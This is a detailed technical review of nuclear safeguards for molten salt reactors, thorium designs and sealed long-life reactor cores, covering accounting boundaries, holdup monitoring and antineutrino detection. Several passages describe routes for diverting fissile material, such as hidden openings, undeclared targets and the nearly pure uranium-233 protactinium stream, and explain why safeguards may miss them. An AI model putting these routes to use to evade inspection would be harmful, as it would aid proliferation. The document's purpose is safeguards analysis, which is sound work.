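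Process monitoring gives earlier and more specific information. Operators will want to monitor the salt's chemistry anyway, for safety and to limit corrosion, and some of that data could show how much uranium and plutonium the salt contains. Instruments at several points can also help distinguish material deposited in a filter from a real loss. The IAEA has experience with this at large plants that separate nuclear material, and Hogue and Dion give Japan's Rokkasho plant and South Korea's pyroprocessing facilities as examples.

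However, sensors are not yet accurate enough to close a balance on a large inventory, and some of the uranium may change into a form they cannot detect. *Planning for Material Control and Accounting at Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue, Luciano and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Argonne in which a flow sensor's concentration readings were about 5 percent off. Most of the error arose because corrosion, alloying and other reactions had converted uranium chloride into substances the sensor does not register, so the researchers no longer knew exactly what it should have read. The same problem will probably occur in a reactor.

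Hogue and Dion suggest starting with the closed box but also measuring the salt. At first, seals and surveillance would provide the assurance, and the measurements would serve mainly to test the reactor codes. Once the codes proved reliable, inspectors could begin to use them for a material balance. They think a small, simple reactor might need nothing inside the box, while a large one with chemical processing would benefit greatly from measurements during operation.

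### Three areas and nine openings

Hogue and colleagues developed this idea into a plan for US licence applicants after discussions with NRC staff. The plan concerns theft, not diversion by a state. *MC&A for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue, 2026) describes these plants as "both reactors and bulk facilities". The group rejected two simpler approaches. If the NRC treated the reactor as a fuel factory, the operator would have to take regular inventories of hot, corrosive salt whose contents change every day, which they considered prohibitively expensive and unnecessary. If the NRC treated it as a light-water plant, the applicant might submit no detailed accounting plan at all, although a thief can remove liquid fuel more easily than a fuel assembly.

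Their plan divides the plant into three material balance areas, arranged along the path of the fuel.

Fresh salt belongs to the first area. Each container has a unique tag and a seal. Staff weigh it on arrival, at each inventory and after emptying it, and they measure the uranium that goes to the reactor. Every nine or twelve months, depending on the category of material, the operator closes a balance and calculates the inventory difference and its uncertainty, as a fuel factory would.

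In the second area, the salt loop, the operator takes no periodic inventory. The plan relies instead on a control boundary, a line around the reactor system where the operator controls and records all material that crosses. Where possible, the line follows a physical barrier, such as the thick radiation shield, so that people can reach the salt only at known points.

Used salt, waste and discarded equipment go to the third area. The operator measures the nuclear material in them as they leave the reactor, seals the containers, and then includes them in regular inventories.

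In *Material Control and Accounting for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (2024), Shah, Hogue and colleagues identified the places where something has to pass through the control boundary. Chirayath and colleagues later listed nine such places.

| Opening | What normally passes through it | Meant to carry nuclear material? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel feed line | New fuel salt | Yes |
| Irradiated fuel removal line | Used fuel salt | Yes |
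| Sampling line | Small amounts of salt for analysis | Yes |
| Off-gas outlet | Gaseous fission products | No |
| Cover gas inlet | Gas that fills the space above the salt | No |
| Coolant salt inlet | Clean salt that will carry heat away | No |
| Coolant salt outlet | The same salt after heating | No |
| Equipment hatch | Tools and replacement parts | No |
| Personnel airlock | Staff | No |

The three fuel lines need controls that can tell an approved transfer from an unapproved one. Ordinary seals cannot do this on a pipe meant to carry fuel, so Shah and colleagues propose flow meters, level sensors, scales and radiation detectors. These must measure the total mass crossing the boundary accurately enough for the NRC's accounts. Two different kinds of seal, or a seal and a camera, might be enough for the equipment hatch. At the other openings, the operator could often use the plant's existing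 safety equipment, provided it would reveal any uranium or plutonium.

Hogue and colleagues recommend deciding what each opening needs by listing every plausible route for removing material, from taking a whole container of fresh salt to hiding fuel in a discarded pump. The operator then puts at least two independent controls on each route. Designers can make this easier by including fewer openings or making some physically unable to carry fuel.

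Chirayath and colleagues assessed how well their chosen controls would work against hypothetical thefts through the three fuel lines. They call the assessment qualitative, and Oak Ridge releases the list of controls and the scenarios only to approved readers. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but outsiders have no published detection probabilities to compare with those for measuring the salt. The case for controlling the boundary rests mostly on the failure of salt measurement and on the fact that fuel has to cross the boundary before anyone can take it.

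Chirayath and colleagues also considered using fewer areas. A single area for the whole plant would reduce paperwork but make it harder to connect the inventory at the start of a period with the one at the end. Putting the fresh salt and the reactor in one area would remove the required inventory between them, creating more opportunities to divert fuel from the feed line or add undeclared material to the reactor. An operator could still keep separate internal accounts within one reporting area, which would preserve most of the benefit of separate areas if somebody checked the accounts.

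### What should the records show?

Controlling the boundary does not determine what the operator should report for the salt inside it. *Material Control and Accounting (MC&A) for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (Chirayath, DeGuire and Hogue, 2026) gives three options for reporting it to the US national database.

The operator could measure the uranium and plutonium during operation and report the results. For an old batch of MSDR salt, the error in the plutonium measurement could easily exceed a significant quantity, and the operator would have to explain why the figure had jumped since the last report.

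A second possibility is to report what a reactor code predicts from the operating history. The figures would change smoothly, but they could be wrong by several significant quantities, and nobody would know until the salt came out.

Under the remaining option, the operator would keep reporting the salt as the material that originally entered the reactor, and correct the record only after removing and measuring it. There is a precedent in the US accounts, which record the plutonium in a light-water core only when the fuel comes out. But light-water operators replace part of the core every year or two, while the MSDR's salt could be recorded as fresh uranium for eight years as it built up 150 significant quantities of plutonium. This is tolerable for a regulator who monitors the exits for theft, but it would leave the IAEA with no declared plutonium figure to verify.

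Chirayath and his co-authors seem to lean towards relying on the codes. They expect US plants to use code predictions for the reactor and salt loop, and to improve the codes with measurements of the salt. In the 2025 report, Chirayath and colleagues had questioned whether a yearly figure has any value if the operator cannot determine the quantity when the figure is due.

### When the operator's own state is the suspect

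Neither Shah and colleagues nor Chirayath and colleagues addressed international safeguards, and both groups warn that safeguards could change the boundary and its controls. Several parts of the plan become weaker when the state is the adversary.

Radiation from the salt would quickly kill a thief who handled it without shielding, so a US applicant can argue that some thefts are not credible. Hogue and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not apply to a state, which can provide shielded casks and remote handling equipment. The plan also lets the operator count its own cameras and access restrictions as controls. The IAEA would need its own equipment at the nine openings, or some way to confirm that nobody had altered the operator's data.

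Inspectors would have to monitor material entering the reactor as well as material leaving it. US accounting rules cover plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but the IAEA also tracks natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium because a reactor can turn them into weapon material. A state might add undeclared uranium or thorium through an opening not meant for fuel, and a detector set up to catch highly radioactive salt leaving the reactor could miss it because it is only weakly radioactive.

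A state could also build a hidden tenth opening. At a licensed US plant, this would require a conspiracy among builders, managers and regulators. IAEA safeguards have to rule out such a conspiracy, so inspectors would need to compare the plant with its drawings during construction, before radiation made most of it inaccessible. They would need to repeat the check after any major repair.

The control boundary reverses the IAEA's usual order, in which seals and cameras only supplement accountancy. If a camera failed, inspectors could not recount the fuel as they would at a light-water storage pool. They would have to measure the salt, with the same errors the boundary was meant to avoid. Kovacic, Worrall and colleagues thought that even a routine physical inventory check would be very challenging for an inspector at such a plant, and that the IAEA might have to rely on continuous process monitoring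 instead.

A simulation from Idaho National Laboratory suggests that the salt may keep some evidence of diversion. *Exploring diversion-pathway analysis of a generic molten-salt fast reactor* (2025), which appeared in the January 2026 volume of *Progress in Nuclear Energy*, compares normal operation with three kinds of diversion, one that slowly removed fuel salt and two that separated uranium or plutonium from it. Five isotopes that give off identifiable gamma rays differed statistically between the diversion cases and normal operation, and the differences remained after the diversion had ended.

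That persistence matters most for international safeguards, which the study was written for. An inspector who had lost a month of camera footage could look for the effects afterwards, without having to find 8 kg in 1,200 kg. But the result comes from a computer simulation of one generic reactor. Inspectors would need detectors that can pick out the five isotopes in very radioactive salt. They would also need to know how much those isotopes vary when an honest operator changes power, adds fuel or replaces a filter. The Idaho result is a good reason to test the method at a real reactor, but it is too early to treat the method as a substitute for a recount.

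### What stays behind in the equipment

Even if nothing crosses the boundary unseen, some nuclear material will remain in the equipment after the operator drains and flushes it for inventory. Shah and colleagues expect this holdup in pumps, valves, pipes, tanks, filters, heat exchangers and the off-gas system. If the operator can only estimate the holdup roughly, a thief could take an amount smaller than the error without the loss showing in the accounts. Holdup could also start an accidental chain reaction if too much fissile material collected in one place.

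Nobody has good figures for how much material would stay behind in the equipment of a commercial molten salt reactor. Shah and colleagues use figures from plants that process uranium and plutonium, where the inside of equipment typically retains 10 to 50 g of material per square metre after routine cleaning, and a final filter 10 to 100 g. They caution that temperatures, flow rates and chemistry in a reactor would be very different. At 10 to 50 g per square metre, 1,000 square metres of heat exchanger surface would hold 10 to 50 kg. If that were old MSDR fuel salt, it would contain at most about half a kilogram of plutonium. The amount could be much larger if plutonium or uranium settled out of the salt and collected on the metal.

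Radiation will keep people from inspecting the inside of the plant for most of its life. In 1985, more than fifteen years after the last run of Oak Ridge's 1960s test reactor, the radiation inside its vessel was still about 22 grays an hour. Scaling up from such figures, Shah and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 grays an hour at a commercial plant, enough to deliver a fatal dose in well under a minute. They expect operators to measure the holdup in smaller systems during maintenance, and in the core and heat exchangers only when these reach the end of their lives.

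To follow deposits between shutdowns, Chirayath and colleagues suggest fixed radiation detectors at the filters, the pump and both ends of each heat exchanger. Each detector's shielding would have a narrow opening aimed at one piece of equipment. Simple counters would be enough, since the aim is to find where material is collecting, not how much. The operator would subtract the average of the other detectors' readings from each reading. If three counters recorded 1,000 counts a second and a fourth recorded 1,300, the extra 300 would point to a deposit near the fourth.

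A simple counter cannot identify what has been deposited, though. Ruthenium, molybdenum and other fission products also plate out on metal, and some of them are strongly radioactive. A rising count is therefore a reason to flush the loop at the next shutdown and measure that spot with a germanium detector and neutron counters. Even then, radiation from the steel itself may interfere. Chirayath and colleagues say that the monitoring scheme has yet to be shown to be feasible.

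Discarded equipment carries holdup across the boundary. Chirayath and colleagues propose three ways to deal with an item such as a used pump. Staff could leave it inside until its radiation had fallen enough for them to measure it outside. They could move it out in a sealed, shielded cask and measure it later, or take it straight to a shielded room with cranes, robots and detectors. A shielded room would allow the earliest measurement but would be expensive to add to a power station. With a cask, the accounts would include a sealed, unmeasured item for months or years.

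### Uranium in the charcoal bed

The best-known case of holdup comes from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a test reactor at Oak Ridge that ran from June 1965 to December 1969. According to *Criticality safety study of the MSRE auxiliary charcoal bed*, the operators transferred about 4,710 kg of salt to two drain tanks when the experiment ended. The salt, which froze and stayed in the tanks, contained about 36.3 kg of uranium, including nearly 30.5 kg of uranium-233, and 675 g of plutonium.

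In April 1994, a gas sample from the off-gas system first indicated that some of the uranium had moved. *Molten Salt Reactor Experiment* (Sautman, 1995), a staff report for the US board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites, describes how investigators found that several kilograms of fissile uranium had travelled from the tanks through the off-gas pipes and collected in a short section of a charcoal bed. Sautman's concern was safety, because water reaching the uranium might start a chain reaction.

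The uranium had moved along the pipes as uranium hexafluoride, a gas that formed when radiation in the salt released fluorine. *Chemical aspects of the trapping and recovery of uranium hexafluoride and fluorine*, an Oak Ridge paper about the clean-up, says specialists knew that radiation could release fluorine from the salt, but that the formation and escape of uranium hexafluoride were "unexpected". It adds that gases had been moving towards the charcoal since the shutdown in 1969.

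In a review, the National Academies estimated that the charcoal bed held about 2.6 kg of uranium and that the connecting pipes and traps held an unknown amount. The uranium in the bed was about 7 percent of the amount that had gone into the tanks. If it had the same mix of isotopes as the rest, it contained about 2.2 kg of uranium-233, a little over a quarter of a significant quantity.

Nobody stole the uranium and it never left the site, so a control boundary drawn outside the charcoal bed would have stayed intact. Yet for up to 25 years the records listed uranium in the tanks that was not there. Measuring the salt to within 1 percent would have revealed the shortage, because the error on 36.3 kg would have been only 0.36 kg. In a commercial reactor with 1,200 kg of plutonium, a deposit of 2.6 kg would be smaller than a 1 percent measurement error, so the operator would depend on local detectors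 to find it.

The off-gas line is also one of the six openings that Oak Ridge does not expect to carry nuclear material. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may need no controls if filters inside the boundary would catch any uranium or plutonium. The charcoal bed did catch a good deal of uranium. But workers at a commercial plant would replace filters and take the old ones away, so the operator has to measure every used filter, as Shah and colleagues also recommend. The monitoring has to continue after shutdown for as long as the salt remains on the site.

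### A thorium reactor with its own processing plant

Some designs separate nuclear material from the salt while the reactor runs. *Safeguards for the Lithium Fluoride Thorium Reactor* (Reed, Evans and Kovacic, 2022) examines one such design, by the Alabama company Flibe Energy, for US accounting rules and with future IAEA safeguards in mind.

The reactor has a fuel salt, in which uranium-233 splits and releases neutrons, and a surrounding blanket salt, in which thorium absorbs some of them. The thorium turns into protactinium-233, which decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of 27 days. Protactinium left in the blanket would absorb more neutrons and produce less fuel, so the plant continually moves it to a decay tank outside the reactor vessel. The uranium-233 that forms in the tank goes back to the reactor as fuel.

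In a model of a 600-megawatt plant, the tank always contains 3 to 8 kg of uranium-233 and 27 to 28 kg of protactinium, about nine-tenths of it protactinium-233. With that much protactinium, about 0.6 kg of new uranium-233 forms each day, or one significant quantity in less than two weeks. The uranium is almost pure uranium-233, whereas 8 kg of plutonium in the MSDR's salt is mixed with 800 kg of uranium. The tank also contains few fission products, and Reed and colleagues could not assume that its radiation would deter a thief.

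Protactinium also creates a gap in the accounts. States declare uranium, plutonium and thorium to the IAEA but not protactinium, although it decays into uranium-233 in the tank. Hogue and Dion think that inspectors might have to verify it too. Inspectors' instruments are not well suited to this, because most were developed for uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-233 and uranium-235 respond so similarly to neutrons that active interrogation cannot easily distinguish them.

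A boundary around the whole plant would be a poor answer here, since it would enclose a stream of separated uranium-233 that nobody was measuring. Measurement is more promising than in the fuel loop because the tank holds only 35 kg, and a 1 percent error on that is 0.35 kg. But more than 230 kg of uranium-233 would pass through the tank in a year, so a steady bias of 1 percent would add up to about 2.3 kg. That is almost all of the 2.4 kg error that inspectors can tolerate when looking for a loss of 8 kg.

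Flibe's process may offer a better measurement than that. An electric current moves protactinium and uranium out of the blanket and replaces them with thorium from a metal rod. The charge that flows indicates how much thorium has dissolved, and therefore how much material went to the tank. Reed and colleagues recommend using the charge to check the other measurements.

They also compared five arrangements for the tank. Flibe could keep the single tank, or use several small ones that fill either continuously or in batches. Small tanks are easier to measure because less of the radiation is absorbed before it reaches the detector. Under a fourth option, the operator would disconnect and seal each batch while the protactinium decayed. Inspectors could then count the sealed containers, which would allow item accounting in this part of a liquid-fuel plant. The last option removes the tank and leaves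 the protactinium in the blanket, which considerably reduces fuel production.

Another of their suggestions, adding fission products to the tank, shows how the two kinds of safeguards can conflict. It would make the tank's contents more dangerous to steal but harder for both the operator and the IAEA to measure, and it would do little to stop a state. Flibe revised its design in 2021 in response to the study's recommendations.

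### Reactors built and planned

The United States has had little opportunity to test any of this on a working reactor. As Hogue and colleagues noted, by January 2024 there was no licensed liquid-fuel molten salt reactor whose accounting plan an applicant could copy. In September 2024, the NRC issued a construction permit for a 1-megawatt research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas, but the permit does not allow the reactor to operate. The US Department of Energy had chosen another project for support in December 2020, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, led by Southern Company. It is meant to prepare for TerraPower's much larger chloride reactor, which Shah and colleagues describe as planned for the mid-2030s. In May 2026, the Oak Ridge team still called its control boundary conceptual.

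The commercial designs would give inspectors quite different opportunities to measure material. TerraPower's reactor would add fuel and clean the salt while running, so material would cross the boundary often. Terrestrial Energy's IMSR-400 would also take new fuel during operation, but it has no online fuel cleanup, and its pumps and heat exchangers sit inside a core unit that the operator replaces every five to ten years. Each replacement would give inspectors a chance to measure the holdup. Some European designs would add no fuel between core loadings, so the feed line would go unused for years.

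China has gone further with TMSR-LF1, a 2-megawatt thorium test reactor in Gansu province that first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023. Its operators added thorium to the fuel a year later, and in November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that the reactor had converted thorium into uranium. It is the first molten salt reactor to run since Oak Ridge's shut down in 1969. It could supply the measurements of real fuel salt that the codes and sensors need, but it is too small to show whether inspectors could find 8 kg missing from a commercial plant. At full power it splits less than 1 kg of heavy atoms a year, so even if it replaced every atom it used with new uranium-233, it would take about a decade to make one significant quantity. As with its pebble-bed reactors, China decides whether to offer the plant for IAEA inspection.

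## How can inspectors verify a core that stays sealed for years?

Unlike the salt loop of a molten salt reactor, the vessel of a long-life core may stay shut for ten years or more, so a state has fewer chances to remove fuel and inspectors have fewer chances to look inside. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project notice from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, treats the effect on inspections as an open research question, because IAEA methods developed around reactors that refuel every year or two.

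### One opening in ten years

The IAEA has traditionally allowed three months to detect a loss of irradiated plutonium, and ten years contain 40 such periods. The table compares those 40 periods with the number of chances inspectors have to look inside the core, counting the final discharge as one.

| Time between refuellings | Openings in ten years | Three-month periods per opening | Longest wait to recheck the core |
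|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4 | 1 year |
| 18 months | 6 | 6 | 18 months |
| 2 years | 5 | 8 | 2 years |
| 10 years | 1 | 40 | 10 years |

None of these reactors opens often enough for inspectors to meet the three-month goal by looking at the fuel. Even with yearly refuelling, they depend on seals and cameras for three of every four checks. The longer the cycle, the longer they must wait to look at the fuel after a seal fails. If a seal breaks at a random moment, the next opening is on average nine months away at a plant with an 18-month cycle and five years away at a plant with a ten-year cycle. The problem grows during the cycle, because a fresh core of low-enriched uranium contains no plutonium and so falls under the one-year goal rather than the three-month one.

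### What has to hold until the core opens

Inspectors have to count and measure the fuel before the vessel closes, because a seal only preserves what they have already verified. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (2024), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, warns that a core sealed in a nuclear-weapon state may reach its buyer without that check.

After closure, the IAEA's criteria for a core this hard to reach call for the same dual containment and surveillance that Slabber planned for the PBMR, as Boyer and colleagues explain. Some invented failure rates show why one device on each route is not enough. Suppose a camera has a 1 percent chance of failing in any three-month period, and inspectors repair it at the end of that period. The chance of at least one gap is 6 percent over an 18-month cycle but 33 percent over ten years:

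1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Adding a second, independent device on the same route lowers the ten-year chance of losing coverage to 0.4 percent, because both devices would have to fail in the same period. This assumes that the devices fail independently. If a power cut or similar event has even a 0.1 percent chance of disabling both in any period, the ten-year chance rises to about 4 percent.

The seals also have to last. *Safeguards considerations for SMR fuel cycles* (Swan, 2022), an IAEA presentation on small modular reactors, listed seals for factory-sealed, transportable cores among the agency's future needs. Whitlock and colleagues at the IAEA still listed them in a presentation in October 2024. Neither presentation gives the number of years such a seal must last, which depends on where it is placed. Inspectors can replace a seal on the outside of the vessel during a visit, provided they examine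 the old one and a second device covers the changeover, but a seal behind the radiation shield has to work for the whole cycle.

Inspectors also need to learn quickly when a device fails, which is difficult at a remote site. Swan points out that distance makes unannounced visits less of a deterrent, and that remote monitoring requires a reliable, secure, high-bandwidth connection. If a camera reports every day, the IAEA can send someone to repair it within days or weeks. If inspectors collect the recordings once a year, a failure could go unnoticed for nearly a year.

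Inspectors also need an independent record of the reactor's power. *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the plutonium a reactor has produced from the plutonium still in its core. The power history gives the first figure, and a difference between the two may indicate diversion. The IAEA already measures power at some research reactors from the coolant's flow and temperature rise, and Swan suggests a thermal power monitor for microreactors. A power record would also help inspectors judge a gap in the camera footage. At most reactors, the operator has to shut down before removing fuel, so a camera failure at full power is much less worrying than one during a shutdown.

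### Room for a hidden target

A power record would not necessarily reveal undeclared irradiation. A core that has to run for ten years starts with much more fissile material than it needs to sustain the chain reaction. The operator offsets this excess with neutron absorbers and withdraws them gradually as the fuel burns. A state could put uranium targets into the core and withdraw some absorbers early to compensate. The reactor would run at its declared power while the targets captured the spare neutrons and turned into plutonium. Swan and Whitlock both list this among the safeguards challenges of long cycles.

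The risk depends on the reactor's power. A reactor splits about 1 kg of heavy atoms for every gigawatt-day of heat. If the targets capture one neutron for every ten fissions, at 100 megawatts of heat they would produce about 3.7 kg of plutonium a year and reach a significant quantity in a little over two years. At 10 megawatts, they would need about 22 years.

The state would still have to get the targets in and out of the vessel. Sealing the vessel makes this harder, but the state could load the targets before closure and remove them at the final discharge, after years of irradiation. Inspectors therefore have to examine everything that goes into the vessel, not just the declared fuel, and watch the discharge as closely as the loading. They also have to check whether any channels for control rods or instruments are wide enough for a target to pass through.

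### What happened at Monju

The IAEA has long experience with sodium-cooled fast reactors, where inspectors cannot see the fuel. Liquid sodium is opaque and reacts violently with water, so machines move the fuel inside closed equipment. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches For New Fast Reactors* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes the safeguards at Monju, a Japanese reactor with a heat output of 714 megawatts. Its core held 198 assemblies of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, surrounded by 172 assemblies of depleted uranium for breeding more plutonium.

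Monju's designers planned to refuel it twice a year, so it was not a long-life core. But after a sodium leak and fire in 1995, it stood idle for years with fuel in the vessel. IAEA inspectors were still visiting every month in 2007 because the plant also stored fresh plutonium fuel, and the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such fuel within one month.

The safeguards at Monju tracked each fuel assembly as it moved through the plant. Fresh assemblies were stored in pits under electronic and metal seals. A neutron counter at the storage exit could detect missing fuel rods. A machine on rails then carried the assembly to a tank of sodium and on to the reactor. Neutron and gamma detectors monitored the machine, the tank and the top of the reactor vessel, and seven cameras covered the routes. Inspectors compared the timing and strength of the radiation peaks with the movements the operator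 had declared.

Beyond the first neutron counter, the system's detectors could do little more than count assemblies and tell broad types apart. Durst and colleagues worried that someone might remove a fresh plutonium assembly by passing it off as a dummy used to test the equipment. Most instruments had duplicates, but an inspector who loaded write-protected storage media by mistake could lose the next period's data. Garrett and colleagues add that a loss of power or lighting could affect several devices at once, and inspectors might then have no practical way to remeasure the fuel for a long time.

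Engineers were working on some of these problems. By March 2008, they planned to send Monju's data off-site once a day, which could have cut inspections from monthly to quarterly. Japan and the United States also worked together to split the data system into independent modules, so that one fault would disable less of it.

Most of Monju's instruments tracked fuel as it moved. Monitoring a sealed core should be simpler in this respect, because the instruments would only have to show that no fuel had moved. But the IAEA, the operator and outside experts spent years developing custom equipment for Monju, a single large plant. The agency could hardly repeat that effort, or the monthly visits, at dozens of small reactors in remote places.

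### When the record breaks

Boyer and colleagues warn that a fast reactor or pebble-bed reactor may miss its timeliness goals for the rest of its operating life if inspectors lose continuity of knowledge and cannot re-establish it. They think the IAEA could probably never meet the quantity goal again. It would have to report that it could not confirm the absence of diversion, which would affect its conclusions about the whole state.

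If a sealed core is made of numbered assemblies, inspectors can count them at the end of the cycle and establish whether any are missing. That would be far too late if the state had removed fuel in the second year of a ten-year cycle, because it would have had eight years to extract the plutonium. One failed camera could also leave an honest operator under suspicion for most of a decade.

North Korea gave inspectors only intermittent access between 1992 and 1994, and Christensen and colleagues wrote twenty years later that the amount of plutonium it had produced before 1994 was still unresolved. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) compares ways of reconstructing the history of a reactor like North Korea's. Investigators can drill samples from the graphite that slows the neutrons, or sample the spent fuel during refuelling, but both methods require access to the inside of the reactor.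 The study estimates that antineutrino detectors outside the building could determine the amount of plutonium to within about 15 percent without knowledge of the core's history.

### Counting antineutrinos

Antineutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, including a reactor's vessel and shielding. The fragments from each fission give off about six of them as they decay. A state cannot block them, and would have to run a reactor to imitate them.

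Antineutrinos are very hard to detect because they rarely interact with matter. Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*, review the usual method, which needs a large volume of hydrogen-rich liquid or plastic. Very occasionally, an antineutrino hits a hydrogen nucleus and produces a neutron and a positron, the antiparticle of the electron. The positron immediately causes a flash of light. A second signal follows within about 200 microseconds, when another nucleus captures the neutron a few centimetres away. This pair of signals helps identify an antineutrino because few other events produce it.

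The number of detections, N, depends mainly on the detector's mass M, the reactor's power P and the distance L between them:

N ∝ M × P / L²

The rate of detectable antineutrinos also depends on which isotopes are splitting. Uranium-235 yields about 50 percent more detectable antineutrinos per fission than plutonium-239, and their average energy is higher. At a pressurised-water reactor, the rate shifts by 6 to 12 percent as the fuel changes over a cycle of a year to eighteen months, according to *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*. Inspectors can use the total rate to follow power and the spread of energies to estimate how much of that power comes from plutonium.

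Bernstein and colleagues give these results from working reactors. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the random error in a single day's measurement. For Rovno and San Onofre it does not account for background, so the actual error was larger.

| Detector | Mass | Position | Antineutrinos per day | Random error in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovno, Soviet Union | 0.5 tonnes | Below ground, 20 m from core | Almost 1,000 | 3% |
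| San Onofre, United States | 0.6 tonnes | Below ground, 20 m from core | About 500 | 4.5% |
| Nucifer, France | 0.8 tonnes | Inside a research reactor building, 7 m from core | Almost 300 | 13% |
| NEOS | 1 tonne | Below ground | About 2,000 | 2% |

These antineutrino detectors could show whether a reactor was running and follow its power. The detectors at Rovno and San Onofre also recorded the slow change in the detection rate as the fuel burned. Longer measurements reduce the random error but not the uncertainty in the expected rate. In 2011, new calculations raised the predicted rate by about 6 percent, which left earlier measurements below the prediction. A shift of that size is as large as some of the changes inspectors would look for, so Bernstein and colleagues consider calibration at a range of reactors essential.

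Cosmic rays are another difficulty because they produce false signals, and a detector at the surface has little shielding from them. PROSPECT, a 4-tonne US detector, was the first to record about as many antineutrinos as background events at the surface. Operators may not offer a better-shielded site. *From Safeguards Application to Fundamental Physics* (2024) reports that safety rules at Brazil's Angra plant required researchers to put their detector on the surface, which made it harder to separate the signal from the background.

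### Can they find 8 kg?

An antineutrino detector measures fissions, not the amount of fuel. If a state removes some plutonium and keeps the reactor at the same power, the remaining fuel undergoes more fissions and the total rate hardly changes. *Detection of Antineutrinos for Non-Proliferation* puts the change at less than 1 percent when a critical mass of plutonium is diverted, and concludes that the method is unlikely to detect the removal.

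Bernstein and colleagues are more optimistic because they also use the energies of the antineutrinos. They expect an error of 1 to 2 percent in the plutonium inventory of a large power reactor. A core of 200 pressurised-water assemblies might hold about 500 kg of plutonium on average, so the error would be 5 to 10 kg, well above the 2.4 kg that inspectors can tolerate when looking for a missing 8 kg. The same percentage error would be fewer kilograms in a smaller reactor, which contains less plutonium.

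Christensen and colleagues simulated a favourable case, Iran's planned heavy-water reactor at Arak. The 40-megawatt (thermal) reactor would have produced about 10 kg of plutonium a year. In their scenario, it runs for 270 days and accumulates 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors then lose access for a month, return to find the reactor running again, and need to know whether the state has replaced the core.

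The simulated detector weighs 10 to 15 tonnes, fits in a standard shipping container and stands outside the building, 17.5 metres from the centre of the core. It would reveal a complete replacement in about seven days with 90 percent confidence. In 90 days, it would reveal a partial replacement that removed as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium. Bernstein and colleagues give a standard error of 1.2 kg for a 90-day measurement in much the same scenario. By the 3.3-sigma rule, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 4 kg, half a significant quantity. They give the detector's mass as 5 tonnes, probably assuming that it registers every antineutrino interaction, which a real one would not.

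The Arak result may not apply to a sealed long-life core. Arak's fuel was to be natural uranium, in which plutonium soon supplies a large share of the fissions, so an old core looks quite different from a new one. Christensen and colleagues found that the mix of uranium and plutonium fissions changes more slowly in fuel enriched to 3 percent. It should change more slowly still in a core enriched to nearly 20 percent, making a replacement harder for inspectors to recognise. The simulation also assumed that the detector could reject enough background at the surface.

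Many sealed reactors would be much smaller than Arak. Scaling down Nucifer's results suggests that an identical detector 7 metres from a 10-megawatt core would register about 43 antineutrinos a day, against roughly 1,200 background events. After 90 days, the random error in the measured antineutrino rate would be about 9 percent. Some of Nucifer's background came from the reactor it monitored, so a smaller reactor might allow a better result. Even so, the detector could probably confirm only that the reactor had been running, which a thermometer and a flow meter can do more cheaply. At 100 megawatts, the error would be about 1 percent, enough to follow changes in the fuel.

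Standard detectors would also miss the most direct evidence of hidden uranium targets. When uranium-238 turns into plutonium, it gives off two antineutrinos, but neither has enough energy to trigger the reaction with hydrogen that these detectors rely on. Bernstein and colleagues cite calculations that a detector weighing a few tens of kilograms could reveal a breeding blanket from 25 metres away by sensing antineutrinos that bounce off whole nuclei. But the nuclei recoil so faintly that such a detector is much harder to build than a standard one.

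### If the reactor is shut down

A core still emits antineutrinos after shutdown, mainly from long-lived fission products such as strontium-90, ruthenium-106 and cerium-144. Christensen and colleagues calculated that if the detector started running within a month of shutdown, it could confirm within another 30 days that the fuel was still there. Bernstein and colleagues expect only one or two antineutrino detections a day between one and three months after shutdown. Christensen and colleagues estimated a background of about 44 events a day per tonne of detector, so inspectors would have to use the events' energies as well as their number.

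When Bernstein and colleagues wrote, nobody had clearly separated the neutrino signal of spent fuel from that of running reactors. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) reports that the Double Chooz experiment in France has since done so, using data from when its reactors were off. Some of the signal came from fuel in nearby storage pools, so at a site with both a core and stored fuel, inspectors would have to work out how much came from each.

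### Is it worth the cost?

Boyer and colleagues saw little to gain from installing expensive detectors under more than 440 power reactors and hundreds of research reactors when seals and cameras were already adequate. Many safeguards specialists seem to agree. For *Nu Tools*, a study by neutrino physicists and nuclear engineers for the US government, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 experts. The safeguards specialists were satisfied with their existing tools for the vast majority of reactors now under IAEA safeguards. Most of the experts saw some potential in neutrino detectors but no use compelling enough to justify adopting them yet. The study did identify advanced reactors as a possible use.

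The objection is weaker for a sealed core, where the alternative after a failure may be an early shutdown or years of uncertainty. Reactors could also share detectors. An 80 kg prototype called miniCHANDLER travels in a road trailer and can start taking data within hours of arrival. It recorded antineutrinos at the surface beside a 2,900-megawatt reactor, though the measurement took several months. The IAEA could keep a few larger mobile detectors and send one wherever inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge. This would spread the cost over many sites but work only at reactors powerful enough to give a useful signal.

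### An image of the core

Muons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, might help inspectors verify the cores of the smallest reactors. They can pass through metres of dense material, and heavy elements such as uranium deflect them more than light ones do. A computer can build an image of the inside of the reactor by comparing each muon's path before and after it crosses. The method does not depend on the reactor's power, so in principle it also works on a core that is shut down.

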